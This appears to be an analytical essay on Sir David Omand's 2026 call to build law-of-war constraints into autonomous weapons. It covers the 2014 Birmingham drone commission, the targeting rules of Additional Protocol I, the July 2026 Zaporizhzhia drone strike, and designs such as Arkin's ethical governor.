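# David Omand's call for an ethical code in AI-powered weapons

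## What David Omand proposed in June 2026

Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in June 2026 that armed forces should build moral constraints into AI-powered drones and other weapons that can attack without a person's order. He would draw these constraints from the existing law of war. In 2014 Omand had chaired a commission that doubted anyone could ever write that law into a machine, and his argument also describes how he changed his mind.

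An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Meaning-less human control*, a report by Drone Wars UK, a British group that monitors armed drones, quotes a similar definition from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The Reaper drones that the Royal Air Force flew over Afghanistan did not meet this definition, because a pilot on the ground controlled them and decided when to fire. A tethered sea mine, one of Omand's examples, comes close to meeting it, since nobody decides which ship will set it off.

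The law in question is international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to verify targets, choose less harmful means and call off attacks that prove unlawful. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, describes precautions as the duty that gives effect to the other two, and expects autonomous weapons whose makers neglect this duty to have trouble complying with the law.

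### The talk and the essay

Omand spent his career in the British civil service, where he worked at the Ministry of Defence, ran GCHQ in 1996 and 1997, served as the Home Office's most senior civil servant and became the country's first security and intelligence coordinator. He is now a visiting professor at King's College London and has written one book on how intelligence analysts reason and another on the ethics of spying.

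Omand spoke on 3 June 2026 at the Cheltenham Science Festival with Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who advises the Pentagon. The advance notice, Cheltenham Festivals' *Cheltenham Science Festival Announces 2026 Programme* (2026), described the session as one about the brain, covering how people perceive threats, trust allies and choose under pressure. It did not mention weapons. Omand then adapted his remarks into an essay, *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published in Engelsberg Ideas.

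Omand thinks a sound decision combines two kinds of thinking. In the analytic kind, a person examines the evidence, works out the options and estimates what the available resources allow. He places the other kind in the limbic system, a set of structures deep in the brain, which brings up memories, hopes and fears and lets people apply their values. A leader who relies too much on analysis fails to win people's support, while one who relies too much on the other kind substitutes hope for strategy. Omand believes AI can already do the analytic part of a decision to use lethal force, and he asks whether it can also do the moral part.

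Omand thinks that war is moving people from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A person in the loop approves each attack, as a soldier does in choosing when to fire. In his view, people on the loop remain responsible, but as supervisors who set limits in advance, watch the system and can step in.

### The argument, premise by premise

Omand does not number his steps, but there are six of them.

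1. **The speed of combat pushes people out of single decisions.** A hypersonic missile can leave only seconds between the radar warning and the impact. Enemies jam communications, and a swarm of drones can move faster than anyone can follow.
2. **Targeting judgements are weighted trade-offs.** The person deciding sets military effect against civilian harm, and confidence in the target against the pressure of time. A weight, in this sense, is a number saying how much one consideration counts against another.
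3. **Engineers can train an AI system to make these trade-offs.** Human commanders would assign the weights and adjust them to the situation, as they now do with rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force.
4. **Such a system would err less than people do.** Omand expects mistakes and hard cases to continue, only fewer of them than soldiers make in danger and under stress.
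5. **Explicit weights make responsibility traceable.** The system would log its weights, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision afterwards. The commander who set the weights would answer for it.
6. **Rivals already have such weapons, and no ban is likely.** Omand writes that Russia and China have fielded weapons with no human in the loop, and he sees no realistic chance of a treaty against them.

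Omand concludes that a person should take responsibility for the system and its parameters, and that when events leave no time for a person to decide, the machine should decide within its moral constraints. He calls this prospect shocking but sees no alternative.

The first and last premises are meant to show that autonomous weapons are coming whether or not anyone likes them, and the middle four that people could live with the result. Someone who accepts only the first and last must conclude that the weapons are both unavoidable and unlawful, which was roughly the fear in 2014. The middle four, however, would justify leaving more decisions to machines than Omand wants. He reserves machine decisions for cases where time has run out, but if a machine makes fewer errors than a soldier and leaves a better record of its reasons, it is hard to see why it should hand the decision back when there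 is time.

There is also something unsettled in the premise about speed. Omand writes that nobody has chosen to take people out of the loop, and that the conditions of battle leave no other course. Later in the same essay he asks whether European countries can in good conscience deny the technology to their forces, which treats it as a choice after all. His examples of extreme time pressure are a British or French warship facing a drone swarm in the Strait of Hormuz and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Both are defences against objects in flight. Omand himself grants that the sea poses easier ethical problems than a crowded city does. So the time pressure is worst in just the places where the moral questions are simplest, and it is less obvious that a force planning to strike a building in a town faces the same clock. (He does also mention the battlefield in Ukraine,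 without going into detail.)

Omand says tentatively that it "should be possible" to train an AI to act ethically. He writes that the change since 2014 is the arrival of generative AI, AI that can write complex code, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. He cites no trial in which one of these systems made a targeting judgement, so his change of mind is an informed expectation, and evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

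### Seven questions for a human operator

The most concrete part of the Engelsberg Ideas essay is a list of what a human in the loop has to assess today. Reworded slightly, the seven questions are:

1. Is the target a lawful military one?
2. How far can the operator trust the intelligence that identified it?
3. What would an attack achieve militarily?
4. How many civilians would it probably harm?
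5. Is that harm proportionate to the military gain?
6. Would some other method reach the same end at a lower cost to civilians?
7. Is there time to wait, or must the operator act now?

Omand thinks there is nothing mystical about these questions. His list is good and covers the three rules of IHL fairly well. The first two questions concern distinction, the next three proportionality, and the last two, roughly, precautions, though Omand does not group them this way himself. He also goes slightly beyond the law by adding a reasonable prospect of success, a test that philosophers of just war usually apply to the decision to go to war.

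The seven items on Omand's list may not all be trade-offs. The fifth clearly is. The third and fourth are forecasts, which a machine or a person can get right or wrong before weighing anything. The first has a yes or no answer in law, because a civilian who takes no part in the fighting is never a lawful target, however great the military advantage. A designer who followed the list would therefore need some fixed prohibitions as well as weights. Omand probably would not object, but "weighted trade-offs" describes only part of what he asks the machine to do.

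Omand denies that machines can be moral agents "in any philosophically robust sense". He claims that the things a machine optimises, and the weights it gives them, can reflect moral reasoning that people have already done and encoded. Elsewhere in the essay he writes more loosely of systems that "can reason morally", but he flags the narrower claim as the precise one, so it is fairest to hold him to it. A machine that is not a moral agent cannot take the blame for a wrongful death, so the premise about responsibility requires a person who can.

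Omand also blurs two meanings of "weight" when he writes of weights that people encode "through training". The weights he describes are a short set of numbers that a commander chooses and an investigator can read. Engineers also use the word for the internal numbers of a neural network, of which a modern system has billions. Those are set by training, not by a commander, and reading moral priorities off them is very hard. The difference matters to his change of mind, because a programmer could have written down a short list of explicit weights in 2014, or in 1974. The new development since then is the trained network, which is far better at making sense of a confused scene. Omand's proposal relies on the old technique for transparency and the recent one for competence, and he does not explain how a designer would combine them.

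### What the 2014 commission found

Omand chaired the University of Birmingham's Policy Commission on the Security Impact of Drones, and Nicholas Wheeler, a professor of international relations, was its academic lead. The commission published its report, *The Security Impact of Drones*, on 22 October 2014. The report lists eleven other commissioners, including a retired general, an international lawyer from Chatham House, an executive of the aerospace company Finmeccanica UK and a lawyer from the legal charity Reprieve.

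The commission expected drones to become an integral part of British air power within twenty years, and it saw no greater ethical problem in remotely piloted aircraft than in other weapons. It pointed to the rules under which the RAF flew its Reapers in Afghanistan. Crews were to release no weapon unless they had a "zero expectation of civilian casualties", according to the launch announcement reposted in BATTLESPACE Updates' *MAKING THE CASE FOR DRONES* (2014). Drone Wars UK, which disagreed with the report's main argument, called it "unashamedly 'pro-drone'". The commissioners nevertheless opposed taking the pilot out of the decision to release a weapon.

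Their reasons went beyond the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, gave the fullest short account of them in its *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014). The commission believed that, for the foreseeable future, nobody could programme autonomous weapons to comply with distinction, proportionality or precautions in attack. It warned that such weapons would encounter situations their makers had not anticipated and might behave in unintended ways. It thought they could carry out complicated tasks but could not make the complex decisions that a person in the loop makes. If an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, the commission thought it would be difficult and perhaps impossible to hold anyone to account. It also appealed to the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that people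 in war remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case.

According to CNAS, the commission's report also analysed claims that autonomous weapons might obey the law better than people do, react faster and reduce collateral damage. It acknowledged that such weapons offered unmatched opportunities for dominating the air, and that these would tempt governments and make a ban hard to get. The commission had therefore considered much of Omand's 2026 case in 2014, including the points about speed, error and rivals, and still opposed the weapons.

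The commission's documents all called for the government to take a leading role at the coming talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The University of Birmingham's summary spoke of a new and widely endorsed "international normative framework", while the launch announcement went further and called for consensus around "an effective ban". In its response, which Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* reproduces, the government called the report a useful contribution to discussion and repeated that highly trained RAF personnel operated the armed drones within the law.

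### Was the 2014 verdict really about 2014?

In 2026 Omand quotes the commission's old finding that nobody could programme lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations in keeping with the Geneva Conventions. The quotation appears accurate. *Birmingham Policy Commission calls for international action on drones and killer robots*, a summary by the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK), quotes the same phrase from the report about the "proportionality necessary for compliance". But Omand introduces the finding with his own words, "with the state of machine learning in 2014", which are outside the quotation and appear in neither the university's summary nor the launch announcement.

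Other passages of the report were much firmer. *UK should campaign for international ban on autonomous killer drones*, a news story from the time preserved by News Sniffer, quoted the commissioners directly. They doubted that "it will ever be possible" to programme autonomous air systems to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. They were also "not persuaded" that anyone would ever programme the laws of war into a killer robot. The word "ever" appears in both statements. The first concerns aircraft, so the commissioners' doubt was not confined to the ground operations that Omand mentions now.

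The day after the launch, Omand and Wheeler published their own article, *Drones are here to stay, but the government must do more*, through the University of Birmingham. They described the task as "well beyond presently conceivable technology", which leaves room for later progress. But a few lines later they listed the values at stake, including the laws of war, the sanctity of life and human responsibility, and wrote, "This is not something that can be programmed."

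Omand's 2026 wording is milder than the original, though parts of the original were softer than others. CNAS's "foreseeable future" is close to how Omand remembers it, and "we doubt" is weaker than "we deny". Still, a doubt about whether something will ever be possible is a forecast, and Omand now presents it as a description of one year's technology. His change of mind therefore withdraws a forecast by the commission he chaired, rather than just updating its assessment of the machines of 2014. Others at the time expected faster progress. BSG's *Killer Robots* (2014), a policy memo from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, predicted that autonomous weapons would become widespread within years rather than decades, and urged states to regulate them instead of banning them.

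### Which objections better technology could answer

Some of the 2014 objections were claims about what machines can do, and progress in AI bears directly on those. Distinction is the clearest case, at least so far as it depends on recognising what a sensor has picked up. The commission wrote of programming, which would require someone to state in code what a combatant looks like, whereas a trained system learns the pattern from examples. Progress has most weakened the contrast between complicated tasks and complex decisions. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and anyone who based the case on machines being unable to handle many-sided problems would have to rethink it.

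Judging proportionality requires both a technical estimate, such as how many people are inside a building, and a moral and legal judgement about how many deaths a given military gain can justify. Machines may come to make the estimate better than people do, but more computing power does not settle the judgement. Omand proposes leaving that to the commander, who would make it in advance and express it in numbers. Whether commanders could do this does not depend on how good the AI is.

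The warning about unforeseen behaviour is also technical, but technical progress does not clearly weaken it. A more capable system can handle more situations, but forces will also use it in more of them. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, a month after Omand's talk, in which AI guided a group of drones that were beyond their operators' control. The developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

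Two things went wrong in that attack. People chose an unlawfully broad class of target, which a machine that worked through Omand's first question might have rejected. There was also an error in the flight path. A weapon that miscalculates its position can apply its ethical code perfectly and still kill the people where it actually is.

The remaining objections, which concern accountability and the Martens Clause, were never about computing. Omand answers the first with institutional rules that require keeping logs and holding the commander who set the weights responsible. Better AI does not make that answer stronger or weaker, and an army could have adopted the rules in 2014. He does not answer the objection based on the Martens Clause. If letting a machine decide to kill offends the public conscience, making its decisions accurate does not obviously settle the matter. Omand comes closest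 to addressing this when he admits that the prospect is shocking and says that Russia and China leave no choice.

Omand's 2026 position differs most from his 2014 one on who decides to attack. On 5 November 2014, two weeks after the report came out, he signed *Open letter to Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond* with two members of Parliament and a retired admiral (Watson, West and Caton, 2014). The signatories asked Britain to require that "individual attacks" stay under meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how much human judgement over force is enough. They also wanted states to carry out weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, before developing systems with much more automation. The British government has since adopted a vaguer test. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*,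 it would find it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that leaves open whether anyone must approve each strike. In 2026 Omand explicitly drops that requirement, saying lethal decisions should remain "under meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision". He does so because of the speed of the weapons and the conduct of Russia and China, not because recent progress in AI requires it. His commission was already aware of both factors when it advised the opposite.

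## Telling lawful targets from civilians

The first item on Omand's list for the human operator is whether the target is a lawful military one. The treaty that covers this question most fully is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which Britain, Russia and Ukraine have ratified but the United States has not. An ethical code based on the law of war, as Omand wants, would draw mainly on about ten of its articles.

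### Whom the law binds

The basic rule, in Article 48, obliges "the Parties to the conflict", normally states, to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 57 also puts duties on individuals, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but neither article puts duties on weapons. Courts can try people for serious breaches under separate rules of criminal law.

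Tsvetelina van Benthem, then a doctoral researcher in international law at Oxford, explained the consequences to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). The law of armed conflict has no terms such as "autonomy" or "human control", she said, only specific obligations that lawyers have to analyse rule by rule. Sir Chris Deverell, a retired general who gave evidence beside her, agreed that a weapon without meaningful human control was not automatically unlawful. (He also thought that in 2023 nobody could comply without such control, because the machines might still make mistakes.)

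A drone, like a rifle, does not itself obey or break the law, so calling a weapon compliant with IHL can sensibly mean that people who use it in certain circumstances are able to meet their own legal duties. Article 36, on weapons review, takes the same approach by obliging a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, for instance because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective, which makes an attack with them indiscriminate under Article 51. Many others can be used lawfully in some places but not in others. Breeze takes this view of autonomous weapons, which she considers lawful in themselves but open to unlawful use. Omand's claim that it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically is therefore incomplete without a statement of where the weapon will operate and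 against what.

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. It prescribes no method, standard of proof or outside check. A rifle stays much the same for thirty years after its review, but software changes. Deverell counted this as an advantage because engineers could retrain a system as the battlefield changed, and he accepted that the force would then need regular reviews as well as simulation, trials and monitoring in use. Omand's proposal complicates review further because he wants commanders to adjust the weights to the context, and approval of a weapon at one setting does not extend to another. The review would have to cover every setting available to a commander, or set limits that no commander could override.

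### Duties before and during an attack

Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or one of a few similar groups. When attackers are in doubt about a person's status, they must treat that person as a civilian. Under Article 52, they must also treat houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilians as civilian when in doubt.

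A member of the armed forces can stop being a lawful target. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or who is unable to fight because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Article 57 sets out how to apply these rules. Before an attack, the people planning it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and drop any attack that would break the proportionality rule. Where several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. Once the attack is under way, it must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military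 one or has special protection.

Breeze explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances of the time, and that the intelligence does not legally have to turn out to be right. In 2014 the UN criticised Israeli forces for an attack that relied on drone footage so poor that, in its view, a viewer could not see some of the trees in the compound, "let alone people". Breeze points out that IHL sets no minimum quality for intelligence, including how sharp footage must be. But she thinks the standard rises with technology, since a force that has more information available must use it. If so, an army that bought better sensors on Omand's advice would also take on a heavier duty to check.

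The duty to cancel is the hardest one to reconcile with a weapon that flies alone. The treaty's wording leaves open who must cancel an attack, so a machine that detected civilians and broke off its attack might well satisfy it. During the Kosovo war, an aircrew attacking the Grdelica bridge hit a passenger train as it crossed. Breeze thinks an automated system could perhaps have intervened in time to save lives, provided that it understood the obligation and had the authority to act. But the duty begins only when something "becomes apparent", and nothing can become apparent after launch if a weapon has no radio link and no software for detecting civilians. It would be perverse if a force could escape the duty by using such a weapon, so the sensible reading is that planners must then verify much more beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of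 war, doubts that they can. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

Doubt also poses a problem for engineers, because software needs a threshold and the law does not supply one. Van Benthem told the Lords committee that states had yet to clarify what "doubt" means and how much certainty the rule requires, and that doubt forms differently depending on an attacker's position. American forces have used a standard of "reasonable certainty" since the late 1980s, according to Breeze. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption would apply only in cases of substantial doubt and would not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

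In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand lists "confidence against time pressure" among the trade-offs that a machine could weigh. The presumption of civilian status limits that trade-off. A shortage of time can excuse a commander for checking less, but it does not permit firing while doubt remains. Britain's declaration relaxes this where soldiers are in danger, but an unmanned weapon often has no soldiers to protect. Breeze suggests that when a target's status is in doubt, an autonomous weapon should risk its own destruction rather than a human life. That seems one of the better arguments for Omand's side, since few armies could order a frightened young soldier to take the same risk. It works less well for a weapon defending a ship with two hundred people on board.

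### What a camera can settle

Deverell described computer vision to the committee as software predicting which of a set of possible labels, such as "tank" or "bush", fits the object in front of the sensor. Legal status as a "civilian" or "military objective", however, depends on what a person or object is doing, for whom, and at what moment, and a camera may show none of this even when the label is correct.

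Once the software correctly identifies a tank in open desert, the legal question is almost settled, because a tank is a military objective by its nature. The tank may still belong to an ally, or its crew may have abandoned it years ago, in which case destroying it may bring no military advantage. The crew may also be climbing out to surrender. But a designer can list these possibilities in advance and test the weapon against most of them.

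A farmer with a rifle is much harder to classify, even with a better camera. The software may correctly detect a man and a gun, but to conclude that he is a fighter, someone would need to know what he has been doing, whom he is with, and whether people in that district usually carry guns against wolves or thieves. Without such knowledge, Article 50 makes him a civilian, and the machine should not fire. A designer could write that as a rule against attacking a person merely because he is armed. The rule would let some guerrillas go, but the law has already accepted that.

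A soldier starting to surrender has the same uniform and face as he did a minute earlier, when he was a lawful target. Only his intention has changed, and the first signs of it are ambiguous. He may have lowered his rifle to reload it. Software can learn to detect raised hands or a white cloth, but enemies can fake these signals, although Article 37 forbids killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. Article 41 protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a force cannot excuse an attack simply by saying that its drone failed to detect the surrender.

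Soldiers attacked by drones may also have no one to surrender to. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, opens with a quotation from a captured Russian who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. He was able to give himself up, but some uses of autonomous weapons would make that impossible. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut two years earlier. He quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy on what happens inside the area that the operators choose: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If this description is accurate, it is hard to see how anyone in that field could have surrendered.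 In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and the old ban on giving "no quarter", which Article 40 restates.

Even accurate recognition can do harm when a civilian joins the fighting only briefly. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Suppose a roofer carries ammunition to a firing position on Tuesday and is back mending a roof on Wednesday. The enemy may attack him on Tuesday, but may only arrest him on Wednesday. A system that learned his face on Tuesday would recognise him just as reliably the next morning, so its designer would need to make his classification as a target expire. Lawyers disagree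 about how soon it should expire, especially for people who fight repeatedly with breaks in between, and the designer would have to choose between their views.

In two real attacks, a false belief about the target's status mattered more than how well the attackers could see. Breeze describes a 2010 air strike in Takhar, Afghanistan. American analysts were tracking a SIM card that they believed had passed to Mohammed Amin, the Taliban's shadow governor of the region, who they thought was using the name Zabet Amanullah. The phone they found belonged to a real Zabet Amanullah, a former mujahideen commander travelling in a parliamentary candidate's election convoy. A local official said the strike killed ten people. The international force in Afghanistan maintained that it had hit the right man. According to Breeze, everyone who investigated concluded that somebody had merged two identities,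 an error that a simple internet search could have exposed.

Moffett cites a more recent case, a strike on 28 February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that American targeting data still listed the building as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. A UN mission considered the attack a likely war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

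A weapon that carried Omand's code but took its facts from that database would have classified the target as lawful. If it had also checked for evidence that its instructions were wrong, such as a playground, it might have turned away. Cameras are much better at ruling out a target than at confirming one, because the sight of children is a strong reason to stop, but the sight of a rifle is seldom enough reason to shoot. An ethical code used only to veto attacks that people had already checked would therefore be better justified than one used to find targets, but Omand's essay does not distinguish between the two.

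### Is the sea easier than a city?

Current practice supports Omand's view that lawful targets are easier to tell from civilians at sea. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. These targets, like tanks, are military objectives by nature. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to such targets and prohibit their use directly against people.

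The law is also a little less strict away from land. Article 49 applies the Protocol's detailed rules on attacks to naval and air operations that may affect civilians on land, but does not otherwise change the separate law of war at sea and in the air. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" for operations at sea or in the air, and all feasible precautions elsewhere. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, treats the two phrases as different standards.

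Omand's own example, a tethered mine in a declared minefield, is a strange one for machine ethics because such a mine cannot distinguish between targets. It will sink a ferry as readily as a destroyer. If the minefield is acceptable, that is because people declared it and civilian ships can stay away. People met the duty of distinction in advance by clearing the area. The case is easy only because the mine does not need to apply moral rules, so it gives little support to the idea of a weapon that does.

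Civilians can be present at sea too. In 1988, over the Strait of Hormuz, the setting of Omand's warship example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board. Breeze blames over-reliance on a semi-autonomous defensive system that mistook the airliner for an enemy aircraft, and commanders who did not question its data. The US Navy's own investigation put less blame on the system. It found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them when the ship's data showed it climbing. On that account, the disaster fits Omand's argument, because stressed people misread correct information. But it also happened at sea, in self-defence, within a few minutes, which are the conditions he regards as simplest. Whether civilians are present seems to be a more useful distinction than whether the fighting is on land or at sea, since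 targets may be easier to identify in an empty desert than in a busy strait.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flying over the city of Zaporizhzhia killed three people. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others.

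In Kramer's account, operators programmed the drone, a small Molniya that resembles a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular gas station. Its computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, stored images of the terrain so that it could navigate by landmarks. Near the station, the software was meant to select its own aiming point, most likely a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise. Instead, the drone crashed into a wall and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

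Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. The drones had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back. Meduza also notes that the American reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but that the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in their article. The public's information about that drone therefore comes largely from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it.

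Some accounts focus entirely on the drone's choice of target. Katola (2026) does so in the headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, and Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, describes a drone that determined its own targets and killed three civilians. Nothing in Kramer's report supports the idea that the software picked out three people, though a hasty reader of these accounts might conclude that it did. The Insider and Castellanos-Jankiewicz both attribute the explosion to a failure to get round a building near the station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". If Kramer is right, even that is slightly too loose, because the operators had first chosen one particular gas station and relied on the category only for the last few metres.

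The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The software selected the aiming point, and the three died because the drone hit something else on the way. The software may also have locked on to a tank and steered straight for it without registering the wall in between as an obstacle. In that case both target selection and navigation failed, but no published account establishes whether this happened.

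A code governing target choice could in principle have stopped the mission before launch. A propane tank at a filling station is not a military objective by nature, but it could become one through its use, for example if army vehicles refuelled there. The operators had picked out one station, so they could have checked this beforehand. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres, for reasons nobody has explained. A rule requiring evidence of military use would have ruled out the gas station unless somebody had that evidence. But the Russian developers would have had to write the rule, and the Russian operators would have had to enter the facts honestly. If they had already decided to hit gas stations, they could have left the rule out or labelled the stations as lawful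 targets. An ethical code restrains a force that wants to obey the law but makes mistakes, and there is little sign that this was such a force.

A second rule might have required the drone to check for people near the tank and break off if it saw any. If the drone had reached the tank, this rule could have saved lives, provided the drone had somewhere harmless to go after breaking off. But it exploded before the final moment, when such a check would normally run.

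A rule about lawful targets could not have prevented the collision with the wall, because neither a person nor the drone had selected it as a target. The remedies for a collision are reliable obstacle detection, a route that avoids buildings, or a fuse that arms only once the drone has confirmed its target. In law, these fall under the planners' duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and under the weapons review that should come first. Kramer calls the guidance system experimental, and according to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. All three people might have survived if a reviewer had required proof that the drone could fly round a building before it flew over a city.

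## How an ethical code could be built into a weapon

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand lists what a moral weapon should take into account but does not describe how an engineer would build one. Engineers could add a separate module that checks each proposed attack against written rules, program the weapon to score its possible actions and choose the highest, or train a model on examples and principles until it behaves acceptably. Omand draws on all three approaches when he mentions "moral constraints", weights that commanders assign, and values that people encode through training. The designs differ in whether a large enough military gain can outweigh the rule against attacking civilians, and in how much an investigator could later learn about why the weapon fired.

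### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the oldest of these designs in 2007. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It is a software module that checks a weapon's proposed action against coded rules and can block the action. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally regard it as the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine.

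The governor works in six steps:

1. The weapon's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "a hospital is nearby". It counts a target as identified only if the software's confidence exceeds a minimum that people set before the mission.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, and a single violation blocks the attack.
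4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack in these circumstances. Without one, the weapon holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. It estimates the collateral damage from each available munition and release point, and searches for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm.
6. It permits the attack if the remaining harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. Otherwise it blocks the attack.

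Arkin kept the law of war separate from the orders for each mission. Mission orders could change from one flight to the next, but changing the legal rules required a special two-key permission. The last step weighs military importance against collateral damage, using a table with five levels of importance. A target at the lowest level justifies no collateral damage, while one at the highest level justifies even "high" damage. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. This weighing comes after the prohibitions and cannot override them.

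The team tested a prototype in simulation, on an unmanned aircraft whose control software they had set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The orders required attacks on convoys, so the governor searched for an acceptable way to attack. It rejected a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital, and found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

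These runs show that the logic works when the facts are right. As Dennis and Fisher point out, Arkin assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war", and his scenarios gave the governor the information it needed. That is a lot to assume, as the outdated American data on the school in Minab showed. In his 2007 report, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called the first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

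Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, argued that war produces more situations than anyone can write rules for. He therefore expected the governor to block many legitimate attacks, and he noted that it could not learn from experience. The cemetery scenario seems to support his objection. Its rule forbade attacks on anyone near a cultural landmark, which is probably stricter than the law, since the law protects the landmark but not the soldiers standing beside it. An army could tolerate wrongly holding fire at a cemetery, but a warship that did so while under attack could be sunk.

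Musandu wanted weapons that learn, within limits. He would let software that finds patterns without human guidance restrain or inspect a proposed attack, but never start one. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military rules, suggests something similar, a small model that only flags breaches of doctrine in the output of a larger planning system. Such a model might handle situations that Arkin's rules did not anticipate, but it would lack the short list of rules that made his governor easy to inspect.

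### A score with adjustable weights

Omand mostly describes a machine that weighs everything together. He wants it to "optimise across these variables" using the weights that commanders have assigned. In the simplest version, the machine scores every possible action, subtracts points for harm and takes the action with the highest total. Dennis and Fisher describe robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that choose this way. Each robot simulates its possible actions, scores them on how close they would bring people to danger and how close they would bring the robot to danger and to its goal, and combines the scores in a weighted sum.

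For a weapon, the formula might be:

Score = confidence × chance of success × military value − w × expected civilian deaths

Confidence here means the probability that the target is a military objective. The weight, w, is the number of points of military value that the commander would give up to avoid one expected civilian death. Suppose a drone finds what looks like a rocket launcher parked between houses. It can strike now (option A) or wait for the launcher to leave town (option B). Fewer civilians would be nearby then, but the launcher might get away. All the numbers are invented.

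| Option | Confidence | Chance of success | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the launcher now | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B: wait | 0.95 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
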